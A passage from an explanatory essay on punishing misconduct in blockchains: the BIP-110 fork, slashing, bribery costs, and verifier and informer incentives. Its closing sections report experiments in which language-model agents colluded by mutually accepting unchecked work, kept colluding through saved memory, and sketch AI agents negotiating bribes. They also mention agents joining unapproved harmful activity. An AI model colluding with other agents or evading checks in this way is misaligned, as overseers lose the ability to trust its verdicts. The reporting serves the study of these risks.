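| 19:33 | A miner finds block 961,631, the last one the branches share |
| 19:36 | The main branch gets a block 961,632 that does not signal |
| 20:12 | BIP-110 miners find their own block 961,632, which splits the chain |
| 20:30 | The main branch reaches block 961,634 |
| 21:49 | The BIP-110 branch reaches block 961,633, when the main branch is already at 961,638 |

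By 11 August the main branch was more than 400 blocks ahead, and the stricter branch had not grown. Miners could ignore the threat of a reorganization. By Nakamoto's formula, even if all the miners who had signalled stayed on the stricter branch, their chance of ever making up the five-block gap at 21:49 was about one in 90 million. orangesurf (2026) had predicted in July that the enforcing nodes would strand themselves on a minority chain for this reason.

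The split was over a single bit in the block header, because the data limits were still weeks from taking effect. It mostly hurt the people enforcing the rule. According to The Defiant's *BIP 110 Bitcoin fork stalls at two blocks*, 3,125 of 27,046 listening nodes were stuck at block 961,633 on 10 August, and their operators could see no new payments. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer and critic of the proposal, estimated that the misdirected hash power cost about $43,000 a day.

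The share of nodes, nearly 12%, is weak evidence of substantial support because a node costs little to run and may handle no money. Counting nodes has the same fault as counting internet addresses. Todd thought the fork could have worked with wide agreement among businesses and large holders, but "only a small and poor minority thought it was a good idea". Lopp, who opposed the fork, adds that a prediction market on its success attracted only 4.6 bitcoins, and that OCEAN, a small pool, was the only pool to support it. Some of OCEAN's miners worked on the main branch.

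Supporters and opponents of BIP-110 drew opposite conclusions from the same blocks. In *BIP 110*, a post to Bitcoin's developer mailing list on 9 August, the developer Jon Atack (2026) suggested marking the proposal closed. Greg Tonoski, who still ran a BIP-110 node, objected that it had activated and that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing it. The developer Murch replied that the branch's only miner had announced it was stopping, and called what remained a "forkcoin". Editors closed the proposal the next day, after a discussion on GitHub.

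### The restart under a new algorithm

The stalled branch could not recover by waiting, because it had inherited the difficulty of the whole network and a new adjustment period had just begun. Luke Dashjr, one of BIP-110's main supporters, estimates in *Draft BIP*, his specification for the restarted chain, that about 0.15% of the earlier hash power remained. At that rate, the next adjustment would have taken about 25 years.

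A few more blocks followed. Lopp counted four in total, but Dashjr puts the last block under the old algorithm at 961,639, which makes eight. Supporters then launched a hard fork at block 961,640 that replaced Bitcoin's hash function with BLAKE2b and cut the difficulty by a factor of about four million. That block had to contain a *New York Post* headline labelled 30 August, as evidence that nobody had mined it weeks in advance.

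Dashjr instead says that the miners produced invalid blocks and attempted a "hostile hard fork". He considers the main chain an altcoin, which he calls "Spamcoin", and the restarted branch Bitcoin. He adds that the new algorithm had a practical purpose, since under the old one the same miners could have returned at any time and overwhelmed the branch.

The restart took effect, and the branch is now a separate coin. *Bitcoin BLAKE2B Chain Split Changes*, a discussion on a Bitcoin Cash forum, lists its rules. Blocks are limited to roughly 300 kilobytes, and the data restrictions run until September 2027. An optional new signature format protects against replays in one direction. The main chain never enforced any part of BIP-110, including the signalling rule, and its miners lost no machines or rewards.

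The new coin may also be exposed to a majority attack by owners of existing mining machines. Machines that compute BLAKE2b already exist because an older coin, Siacoin, uses that function. At the starting difficulty, only about 218 trillion hashes per second were needed to find a block every ten minutes. If owners can adapt Siacoin machines to the new block format, they could attack the new coin and then return to their usual mining.

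### Destroying machines or deleting stake

BIP-110's supporters changed the mining algorithm to get away from miners who outnumbered them. Users of a coin under a majority attack could do the same to punish the attacker, but honest miners would lose money too. Budish valued Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $12.5 billion. If an attacker owned 51% of it, a new algorithm would cost the attacker $6.4 billion and the honest miners $6.1 billion.

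The punishment also works only once. Buterin argued in a 2020 essay, *Why Proof of Stake*, that after the first change of algorithm miners fall back on general-purpose hardware, which an attacker can rent to attack again each time the chain recovers. A participant in the Bitcoin Cash discussion argued that no choice of algorithm can defeat an opponent who controls what the coin pays, because miners mine whatever pays best.

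Deleting stake can be far more selective because validators sign their votes with known keys. A fork can remove the coins behind the keys that supported an attack and leave all other coins untouched. To attack again, the attacker has to buy new coins from the remaining holders.

However, whoever controls the keys to staked coins may not own them. If an exchange attacked with its customers' deposits, a fork that deleted its stake would mostly take the customers' money. Those customers would then campaign against the fork, and so might the exchange's competitors if they feared a precedent. A fork to confiscate a large service's stake would therefore face the most resistance when that stake was most dangerous.

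### Recovering from a censoring majority

Buterin's plan for Ethereum does not require a list of culprits. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake reject every block that contains Alice's transaction.

1. The other 40% build a branch that includes it, starting from a block before the censorship, and vote only for that branch.
2. Users, exchanges and application operators set their clients to follow the minority branch. Clients that have already finalized a conflicting block need a new starting checkpoint, entered by hand.
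3. On this branch the censors appear absent, so the inactivity leak drains their stake.
4. After about 27 days, by the leak's formula, they have lost two thirds of it. The minority then holds two thirds of what is left and can finalize blocks again.

This is a user-activated soft fork by a minority. People have to agree on which branch to follow, and the existing protocol rules handle everything after that. The censors can limit their losses by joining the minority branch, but then they have to accept Alice's transaction. If they vote on both branches, they risk slashing.

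The plan still depends on users recognizing censorship. Buterin has suggested that clients record when they first see transactions and blocks, and warn their users about a branch that leaves them out for too long. This would help people who were online at the time, but a newcomer would see two branches with conflicting accounts of what happened, as after the BIP-110 split, and would have to ask someone which account to believe.

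Waiting also harms the minority, because payments on its branch are not final for almost four weeks and exchanges may suspend deposits. Bribed validators with only slightly more than half of the total stake would lose about 52% of their stake before finality returned. A briber would therefore have to offer them around 17 ETH per 32 ETH staked if they were sure the fork would succeed, or 1.7 ETH if they thought it had a one in ten chance.

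Buterin wants to reserve such forks for failures of Ethereum itself. In *Don't Overload Ethereum's Consensus* (2023), he warned developers against relying on the community to fork the chain if their applications fail. He did not object in principle to validators pledging their stake to another service, provided that only those validators bear the losses if it fails.

His main example is a price feed that gives a contract the dollar price of ether. Validators vote on the price, and users promise to fork away from any majority that lies. This may be harmless while the price is obvious, but another application will need the exchange rate of a country with two rival governments, and a fork would then require Ethereum's users to take sides. Every such promise creates another dispute that could split the chain. It also lets an attacker cause a split by bribing the participants in a minor application,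 so that users fork to rescue it.

### The people who would have to decide

The strongest objection to relying on forks is that a few identifiable people organize them. In the cases above, a few developers wrote the software, and a few exchanges decided which coin customers could trade. An attacker who cannot afford a third of the stake may still be able to bribe these developers and exchanges, or get a court to order them to act.

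In 2021 Tulip Trading, a company belonging to Craig Wright, who claimed to be Nakamoto, sued a group of Bitcoin developers in London. It argued that they owed it a duty to write code restoring its access to coins whose keys it said hackers had taken. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2023. The case ended the following year without a trial, after another judge found that Wright was not Nakamoto, so the question of what developers owe to holders remains open.

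Pressure also works better if the public believes the target has authority. In *BIP 110*, jonatack (2026) opened a discussion about closing the proposal. Some developers wanted to follow the normal procedure, including a four-week wait, so that nobody could accuse them of abusing their position. Greg Maxwell, another longtime developer, objected that this would make the editors of a technical manual look like Bitcoin's government. "Perception of authority is what creates the actuality of it", he wrote, adding that an official-looking repository would be an easy target for attacks.

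The organizers can also be wrong. Maxwell reported that many supporters of BIP-110 had not known it would split the chain, and the proposal did not explain the risk. According to Lopp, developers found two weeks before the split that the software enforced an eighth rule missing from the published list of seven. Anyone who followed the recommendation without checking the code would have agreed to that rule without knowing it.

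The main answer to the objection that developers can be bribed is that they cannot force anyone to install a fork. Ethereum Classic's miners refused one in 2016, Steem's users left for Hive, and almost all of Bitcoin's miners ignored BIP-110. A bribed developer can publish a bad fork, but exchanges and users still have to adopt it. This answer is weaker when the attacker wants to prevent a fork. To protect a censoring majority, the attacker only has to delay a few exchanges or divide the developers until users get used to the censored chain.

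## Who pays to punish

Organizing a fork against a captured majority takes work and can lead to lawsuits, while everyone who holds the coin benefits. Each holder would therefore rather leave the job to others. Economists and biologists studied this problem long before blockchains existed, when they asked why people bother to punish cheats.

### Free riders of the first and second order

The standard model is the public-goods game. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes a version in which ten players each receive $10. They put as much as they like into a common pool, the experimenter triples the pool, and everyone gets an equal share. If all ten put in everything, each ends up with $30. A first-order free rider, who keeps her $10 while the other nine contribute all of theirs, ends up with $37. In rich Western countries, people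 start by contributing about half of their money, but they gradually notice that giving less pays more, and contributions fall to zero.

Now suppose that after each round anyone can pay $1 to take $3 from a free rider. If three of the nine contributors do so, the free rider ends with $28, less than she would have earned by contributing. But the punishers end with $26 each, while the six contributors who didn't punish keep $27 each. Those six are second-order free riders, because they contribute to the pool but let others pay for punishment. If players copy whoever earns most, they stop punishing and free riding returns.

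When the threat of punishment deters everyone, punishers never have to act on it, so they earn as much as players who would never punish. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* that nobody can then tell the two groups apart. Players who would never punish can become more common by chance, until free riders are safe from punishment again.

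### Punishing the non-punishers

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this problem in 1992. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), they found that even if punishing brings the punisher a private benefit, it can spread only to a modest share of the population, because cooperators who do not punish exploit those who do. One solution is to punish the non-punishers too, but this could lead to an endless regress, since somebody then has to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Punishing non-punishers can also sustain harmful customs, and the title of the 1992 paper says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)".

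Under the longest-chain rule, a miner who builds on a block that the others reject loses its own reward. The rule therefore punishes miners who fail to punish, and no further layer of punishment is needed because each miner protects its own income by rejecting the block. But a majority can use the same mechanism to enforce censorship by rejecting every block that contains Alice's payment.

Groups can also pay for punishment in advance. In an experiment that Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, players could pay into a fund for sanctions before they decided what to contribute to the public good. Sigmund and colleagues call this pool punishment and compare it to paying for a police force. In peer punishment, individuals punish free riders themselves after the game. Pool punishment costs money even if nobody breaks the rules, but it reveals who has not paid for enforcement.

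Sigmund and colleagues compared the two in a model with a population of 100, from which groups of five play the game. A contribution costs 1 unit, and the other four players share three times that amount. Full cooperation therefore earns everyone 2, while staying out of the game earns 1. A pool punisher also pays 0.7 in advance. Players usually imitate those who earn more and occasionally try something else at random. When random changes are very rare, the long-run results are:

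| Punishment available | Non-punishers pay no fine | Non-punishers pay the same fine as free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | One in seven are pool punishers, with little cooperation | All are pool punishers |
| Peer only | About 94% are peer punishers | About 94% are peer punishers |
| Both | About 95% are peer punishers | All are pool punishers |

Pool punishment is stable, but everyone earns 1.3 instead of 2. With either kind of punishment, free riders take over unless players are free to stay out. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* reports that result from an experiment in which volunteers practiced each method before some groups could use both.

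Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, report that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations, even when participation is optional. They show that a fund that rewards cooperators, including those who pay for punishment, can get pool punishment started. Proof of stake has a similar source of money. The protocol pays validators in new coins, which slightly dilutes everyone's holdings, so a holder can avoid contributing only by selling. This raises money for enforcement but does not ensure that the people who receive it will enforce anything.

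### Punishers who take bribes

Sigmund and colleagues left open the question of "who guards the guardians". In 2017 Muthukrishna and three co-authors ran an experiment with volunteers in Canada to test what happens when players can bribe the punisher. In the control version, the experimenters picked a new leader at random each round. The leader could use taxes from the other players to punish those who gave too little. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader money. For each player, the leader chose whether to accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing.

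Average contributions to the pool fell by 25% when bribery was possible. A leader gets only one share of the pool but can collect a bribe from every player, so a leader can profit by punishing players for not bribing rather than for not contributing. Leaders with more power to punish had about twice the odds of accepting bribes. When the pool's multiplier was low, stronger leaders raised contributions in the control version and reduced them in the bribery version.

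Transparency helped only in some conditions. Showing players what leaders did raised contributions if leaders were strong or the multiplier was high, though never to the level of the control version. If leaders were weak and the multiplier was low, full transparency had no effect, and revealing only the leader's own contribution lowered contributions. Muthukrishna argues that, without a norm against bribery, people merely learn from transparency how much to pay. A public bribery contract would give validators the same information.

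These were short games for small sums, so the 25% is weak evidence of how validators would behave. But the leaders' incentive also applies to proposers, because they too have power over other people's payments and bear only a small part of the harm from misusing it.

### What code automates

Automatic slashing might seem to solve the problem. People avoid punishing because it costs them something, the argument goes, but code can punish at no cost, so nobody needs a motive to do it.

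The premise about people is largely right. Punishing takes effort and can provoke retaliation, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* notes. The premise about code is right about one step. Once a block contains two conflicting signatures, every node's software deducts the stake, and a node that refused would end up with a different ledger from everyone else. But the conclusion does not follow, because that step depends on four others:

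- Somebody has to watch, which means storing validators' old votes and comparing new ones with them.
- Somebody has to submit the evidence.
- A proposer has to include it, even if the offenders offer money to leave it out.
- Other validators have to build on that block, and users have to follow the branch that contains it.

Watching is easier to secure than contributions to a pool, because one watcher is enough to expose a double vote. But having more potential watchers does not necessarily help. Suppose each of n operators can watch at a cost of $10 and would lose $100 if an offence went unnoticed. If they cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each leaves the job to the others just often enough that watching and not watching are equally attractive. The probability that nobody watches is then

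(10/100)^(n/(n−1)),

which is 1% for two operators and almost 10% for a thousand. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. It disappears if everyone knows whose job it is, but the system then depends on that party, and a briber knows whom to approach.

### Why a bribe can cost less than the harm

Distributing enforcement also distributes the harm from an attack, which makes each enforcer cheaper to bribe. Suppose an attack would reduce the total value of a coin by H, and a validator owns a share s of all coins. If p is the probability that its vote decides the outcome, accepting a bribe costs it on average

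p × s × H,

plus any lost rewards or slashed stake. The briber has to cover only this private loss and can ignore the harm to everyone else.

For example, suppose H is $10 billion and 400,000 validators each own a millionth of the coin supply. A successful attack would cost each validator $10,000. But even if all the others decided by a coin toss, one validator's vote would break a tie only about once in 800 times, so its expected loss from voting for the attack is less than $13. A briber who needs half of the validators could pay them about $2.5 million in total to do 4,000 times as much damage. This gap is why votes for a competing branch on Ethereum can cost only cents when slashing does not apply.

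The gap narrows if the validators are large. An owner with 5% of all coins would lose $500 million in this example. It would also hold an eighth of the stake, enough to decide any close vote, so it might refuse a bribe much below that sum. But an exchange that votes with its customers' coins can be just as large while risking little of its own money. The gap widens again if many small owners replace one large one, even though the system then looks more decentralized.

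Validators who know that their votes are decisive also demand larger bribes. If each of the 200,000 bribed validators demanded compensation for its full $10,000 loss, the bribes would total $2 billion. That is a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on coin holders whom the briber does not have to pay. The briber can reduce the bribes again by recruiting more validators than it needs, so that no single refusal would stop the attack.

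Repeated dealings can also raise the price of a bribe, because a staking service that takes one may lose customers and their future fees. But an anonymous validator has no reputation to lose, and a briber who returns regularly can build a reputation for paying.

### The verifier's dilemma

If the threat of punishment works, watchers find nothing and have little reason to keep looking. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, a term that Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, trace to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues. The dilemma has three steps:

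1. If a system deters cheating, no rational participant cheats.
2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a verifier does best to report success without checking.
3. If no verifier checks, cheating is safe again.

If a check costs $0.10 and catching a cheat earns $1,000, checking is profitable only when more than one item in 10,000 is false. A larger reward lowers this threshold but never removes it. Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments can make constant honesty by everyone an equilibrium if a verifier can only report success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. At best, there is an equilibrium with a little cheating and incomplete checking.

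The theorem does not cover systems that plant errors. If one item in 100 contains a planted error and finding it earns $20, each check earns $0.20 on average and costs $0.10. But somebody has to plant the errors and judge the reports. Zhao and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by basing each verifier's pay on how its report compares with those of other verifiers. A verifier does best to check and report honestly if nearly all the others do.

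Checking an ordinary payment takes so little computation that miners might do it even if it is slightly irrational, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. But in July 2015, about half of Bitcoin's hash power was extending new blocks without fully checking them. When one block broke a newly tightened rule, these miners built a branch of six blocks on it. Other nodes checked the branch and rejected it, so the miners lost more than $50,000 in rewards. The dilemma matters more when checking means repeating a long computation, as it can for a rollup or a machine-learning model.

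### Rewards for reporting

Ethereum pays very little for reports of slashable acts. The reward equals the initial penalty, about $29 for a validator with 32 ETH at the July 2025 price. It goes to the proposer, so a watcher who finds the offence and passes it on gets nothing. An offender who managed to include the evidence against itself would get the initial penalty back but still face the later ones.

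*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) studies rewards for people who challenge false claims, such as those about a rollup's balances. A larger reward may not deter cheating, because a cheat can have an accomplice challenge the false claim and collect the reward from the cheat's own deposit. The protocol must therefore destroy part of the deposit, and the rest must still cover honest challengers' costs.

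If only one challenger can win, the reward tends not to end up with honest challengers. If the cheat sells the right to go first, its accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment comes back to the cheat. If block builders sell that right, honest challengers bid away their profit and cannot recover the cost of finding the fraud. A fair lottery avoids both problems, but the reward has to grow with the number of challengers, since each pays to investigate and only one wins.

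Lee and colleagues prefer to split the reward equally among all valid challengers, which removes the benefit of going first. Suppose the deposit is $100,000, accomplices make up 40% of the challengers, and the cheat's side should lose at least $70,000. The protocol can then pay out at most 75% of the deposit. If there are 100 challengers with costs of up to $500 each, it must pay out at least 50% to cover them, so any share from 50% to 75% works. With 200 challengers, no share meets both limits. By the paper's formulas, the equal split needs at least as large a reward as the fair lottery, because every winner also has to pay to complete its challenge.

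An attacker can also bribe watchers to stay silent. Mouallem, Eyal and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, compare two ways of paying n watchers who each lose a penalty λ if they fail to report an event that somebody else reports. In the simpler scheme, watchers who raise the alarm share a fixed bounty c and the protocol destroys the penalties. An offer of c + λ is enough to silence any watcher, so silencing all of them costs at most

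n × (c + λ).

The other scheme gives the penalties to those who report. If everyone else stays silent, the one remaining watcher can collect n − 1 penalties, so silencing all n costs about

λ × n × (n − 1).

With 100 watchers, a penalty of $1,000 and a bounty of $10,000, the cost of bribing the watchers to stay silent rises from $1.1 million to $9.9 million. Mouallem and colleagues prove that no scheme with a fixed budget and fixed penalties can make this cost grow faster than the square of the number of watchers. The scheme narrows the pricing gap by making silence expensive for each watcher, however little the watcher would lose from the attack. But the model assumes that reports reach the chain within a known time, so it does not cover an attacker who also bribes the proposers.

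### Informers against secret coalitions

Some collusion leaves no trace on the chain, such as when a committee decrypts users' encrypted transactions early. Cryptographers have designed schemes in which at least one colluder obtains a proof of the collusion and could betray the others. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) ask whether that colluder would want to.

Suppose all n members have to collude and each would gain V. The protocol takes a deposit of slightly more than V from each. If any proof of collusion arrives, everyone loses the deposit. The informer receives a reward slightly larger than the deposit if exactly one proof arrives, but nobody gets a reward if two or more do. Staying silent is not stable, because any member with a proof gains by informing. Once somebody informs, at least one member loses more than it gained from colluding and would have done better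 to stay honest, so the coalition does not form.

The colluders can respond with their own contract. Each locks up a second deposit, which the contract destroys if anyone informs. Kelkar and colleagues prove that this can defeat any reward scheme. An informer can gain at most the protocol deposits of the other n − 1 members, so a second deposit of that size is always enough to deter informing. This holds even if informers are anonymous and an informer's proof identifies every colluder.

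The protocol can still make retaliation very expensive. If it takes a deposit of slightly more than V + γ from each member and gives all the deposits to a single informer, the colluders' contract fails unless at least one of them locks up more than (n − 1) × γ. With 1,000 members, adding $1,000 to each protocol deposit raises this threshold to $999,000. The protocol has this advantage because it can pay one informer with everyone's deposits, while the colluders have to deter each potential informer separately.

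This defence requires a good estimate of V, and a rich enough coalition can overcome it. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) adds that Kelkar and colleagues mostly take the evidence of collusion as given, while two other studies show how to generate it. The defence works best for a permanent service whose customers come and go. The operators can leave their deposits in place indefinitely, but a customer who buys a secret favour will want its retaliation deposit back, and can inform safely once the deposit is returned.

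### Betting against the system from outside

All of these rewards and penalties assume that the designer knows roughly what an attacker could gain. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that no open system can know this. They make three assumptions:

- Anyone can join under a weak identity, so police cannot reliably find attackers.
- Outsiders can temporarily raise as much money as the system is worth.
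- The system relies on participants not doing something that would lose them money, and would malfunction if they did it.

An attacker can join the system, behave well at first, and quietly bet against the coin on an outside market. Once the bet is large enough, the attacker does what the designers assumed nobody would do. The attack loses money inside the system, but the bet earns more when the coin's price falls. Even a failed attack may be profitable if it convinces traders that the system is weaker than they thought. Ford and Böhme conclude that a system secure only against rational participants is insecure, because a rational attacker can have a reason to act in ways that look irrational within the system.

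The argument identifies a motive but does not show that every attack is profitable. If an attack cost $30 billion in slashed stake and halved the coin's price, the attacker would need to bet more than $60 billion against the coin to profit. Other traders would have to take the other side of those bets, which would total more than twice the Bitcoin futures open on the major crypto exchanges in April 2024. Bets that large could also move the price or reveal the plan. A high enough penalty can therefore still deter attacks, but the designer has to compare it with the size of outside markets, which grow along with the coin. Ford and Böhme call their argument an informal sketch and accept that it does not apply where participants are identifiable and courts can reach them.

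They also suggest avoiding this problem by assuming only that people need rewards to join and that most of them then behave honestly. How many honest participants a system needs depends on the rule they enforce. One is enough to challenge a false claim about a rollup, and one willing member of FOCIL's 16-person committee can put Alice's transaction on the list. To prevent a majority from censoring blocks, honest validators need about half of the stake, and if they fail, users have to organize a fork.

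There is little evidence that enough participants would refuse a bribe. In public-goods games without punishment, contributions fall as players see others profit from giving less. Validators may be more reliable because they run standard software that, once installed, follows the rules without any effort from them. But more than 90% of Ethereum's validators added mev-boost, so most operators change their software when a ready-made program raises their income. Mev-boost doesn't break the protocol's rules, though, and some of these operators might refuse a program that did.

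## AI agents as enforcers and as bribers

Blockchains already automate enforcement, but with software that follows fixed rules. A validator's client signs votes according to its code and cannot detect a bribe offer, so a person has to install new software before the validator can take a bribe. The trading bots that compete over transaction order react to each other within fractions of a second, but they too usually follow a strategy that a programmer chose.

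A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls other software to carry them out. Such an agent could take a person's place in a bribery attack by searching for bribery contracts, reading their code to check that they pay, negotiating a price, and writing its own contract to recruit partners. It could also behave honestly for months and deviate only when a block holds an unusually large profit. A few cents for a vote is too little to interest most operators, but an agent has to examine only one such offer and can then accept every similar one automatically.

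### How far AI agents handle money

There is no good evidence that language models decide how any sizeable stake is voted, but they do make payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, one of the largest rollups.

The number of payments is a poor measure of how much money agents control. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracker whose figures warrant caution, puts the total settled between agents at about $1.0 million, roughly the stake of eight Ethereum validators at the July 2025 price. The tracker could identify only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses as agents, and 446 addresses made 87% of the payments.

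A survey of payments between agents, also titled *SoK*, describes the systems built around such agents as early prototypes. Owners can limit an agent by letting it call only certain contract functions, giving it a spending allowance, or using a wallet that checks each transaction against their rules. The survey lists misuse under valid authorization as one weakness. For example, a bribe within the allowance would look like any other purchase.

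### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Experiments on collusion among AI agents mostly use artificial tasks, but they test remedies that a blockchain might rely on. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether agents that had started colluding would stop once the reward ended or one of them was replaced.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each checked a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log. The logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but messages were limited to 200 characters, so the agents could obey only by rejecting. However, they earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and the work was usually sound, so accepting earned more points on average. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

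Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted it under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
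| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and memory sustained it. When a newcomer replaced one agent and the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even with a newcomer built on another model. It resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs.

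The agents were breaking a rule they could not satisfy, so their collusion was closer to a shared habit of cutting corners than to a plot to steal. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The penalty was mild and roughly cancelled the reward for accepting sound work, whereas slashing can take a validator's whole stake. The experiment therefore does not show that slashing would fail. But slashing leaves the agent's memory intact, so an operator who restarts the same agent with a new key may bring back the habit.

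### Deposits and anonymous informers

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties that can exceed the gain from colluding. Ten simulated agents chose tasks worth 100 each from a shared pool, and groups of two to five could collude by monopolizing tasks or blocking other agents. Each agent left a deposit. An agent that anonymously reported its partners received their deposits, but it had to lock up a deposit of its own, which it lost if the report was false.

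Without deposits, every agent given the chance colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, equal to the pay for ten tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 2,000. With high randomness, collusion fell close to zero for all the models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

Removing the informers' anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. Without a reward for informers, its rate fell and then rose as the deposit grew, reaching 53% at a deposit of 4,000. The rise is hard to explain as rational calculation, because a larger penalty should not make collusion more attractive. Protocol designers therefore cannot assume that AI agents will respond to penalties as game theory predicts.

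The scheme has two weaknesses on a blockchain. Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to protect informers from retaliation, but the colluders' second deposits described earlier can deter even anonymous informers. The scheme also depends on an honest manager to judge the evidence and watch whether the accused agents behave as reported. A public blockchain has no such manager. Its protocol can punish misconduct that signatures prove, but other accusations would need a vote by validators, who may be taking the same bribes.

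### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort the tools that governments use against collusion into five groups and ask how each could apply to AI. A blockchain could adopt a version of all five:

| Tool | Form on a blockchain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Slashing, removal of validator keys | Requires proof of an offence |
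| Leniency and whistleblowing | Reward for a valid report | Agents may have no agreement to report |
| Monitoring and audits | Public record of votes and blocks | Agents' instructions and memories stay private |
| Market design | Random committees, sealed bids | Agents may act alike without communicating |
| Governance | Disclosure of models, forks | Nobody can verify the disclosures or order a shutdown |

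Sanctions work better on a blockchain than in most other settings. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which part of an AI system caused the collusion, and that a developer can escape a ban by releasing a slightly altered copy. Slashing avoids both problems because it takes the stake behind a key, regardless of which program used it, and an altered copy needs new stake.

Leniency is harder to apply to AI agents. MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing the European truck cartel to the authorities. It knew that it belonged to a cartel and could prove it. An agent that has drifted into a harmful pattern may have no secret agreement to disclose, and a reward for disclosure may lead an agent to invent one.

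Auditors face the same difficulty as with client bugs, since two agents may vote alike because they made a deal or because they learned from the same data. Even complete logs might not show which reason is correct.

### Would many AI enforcers resist capture?

The optimistic argument is that if agents are cheap to run, a network can have thousands of enforcers instead of a few dozen companies, so a briber has more parties to persuade. Agents could also recheck every block and record when each transaction arrived, which would make censorship easier to establish and weaken the verifier's dilemma. An operator could bind its agent in advance, for instance by locking a deposit in a contract that destroys the deposit if the agent claims a known bribe. Some experimental evidence suggests that having more participants helps. According to Cahyono, an earlier study found that adding sellers to a simulated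 market reduced collusion among language models, though not steadily.

AI agents could also make bribery easier. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model and respond to an offer in the same way. A briber's agents can contact every validator at little cost and close a deal within one 12-second slot, long before users could organize a fork. Binding contracts also make a briber's promises credible, which removes a main objection to the P + ε attack.

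Copies of a model may not need to exchange messages to coordinate. Cahyono cites research in which models of the same family were more likely to settle on the same choice when they could not communicate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, mention a 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents joined in harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents involved refused.

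The optimistic argument is sound if the agents decide independently. Similarity between agents is not always harmful, since copies of a model that reliably refuses bribes would all refuse. But if the agents run the same model, a mistaken judgment about whether it refuses bribes would apply to all of them at once.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how similarly models respond to bribes, but there is plenty of evidence about how similar their errors are. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million rough estimates of unknown quantities from 15 open models. The errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models.

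Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, because each question led all the copies to err in the same direction. The copies did not influence one another, and the rest of their errors were unrelated.

Larger commercial models also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such shared failure would be expected from independent judges. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. This 5.2% rate was more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard model based on their pairwise correlations. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error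 correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Models also often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. In a much smaller test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option on about 70% of the questions that both missed.

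Using models from different families helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models on false statements, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another method of reading the judgements, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Tieman and Markou had more success choosing models by how differently they compose their answers. Majority votes by groups of five chosen this way produced about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other, equally capable groups.

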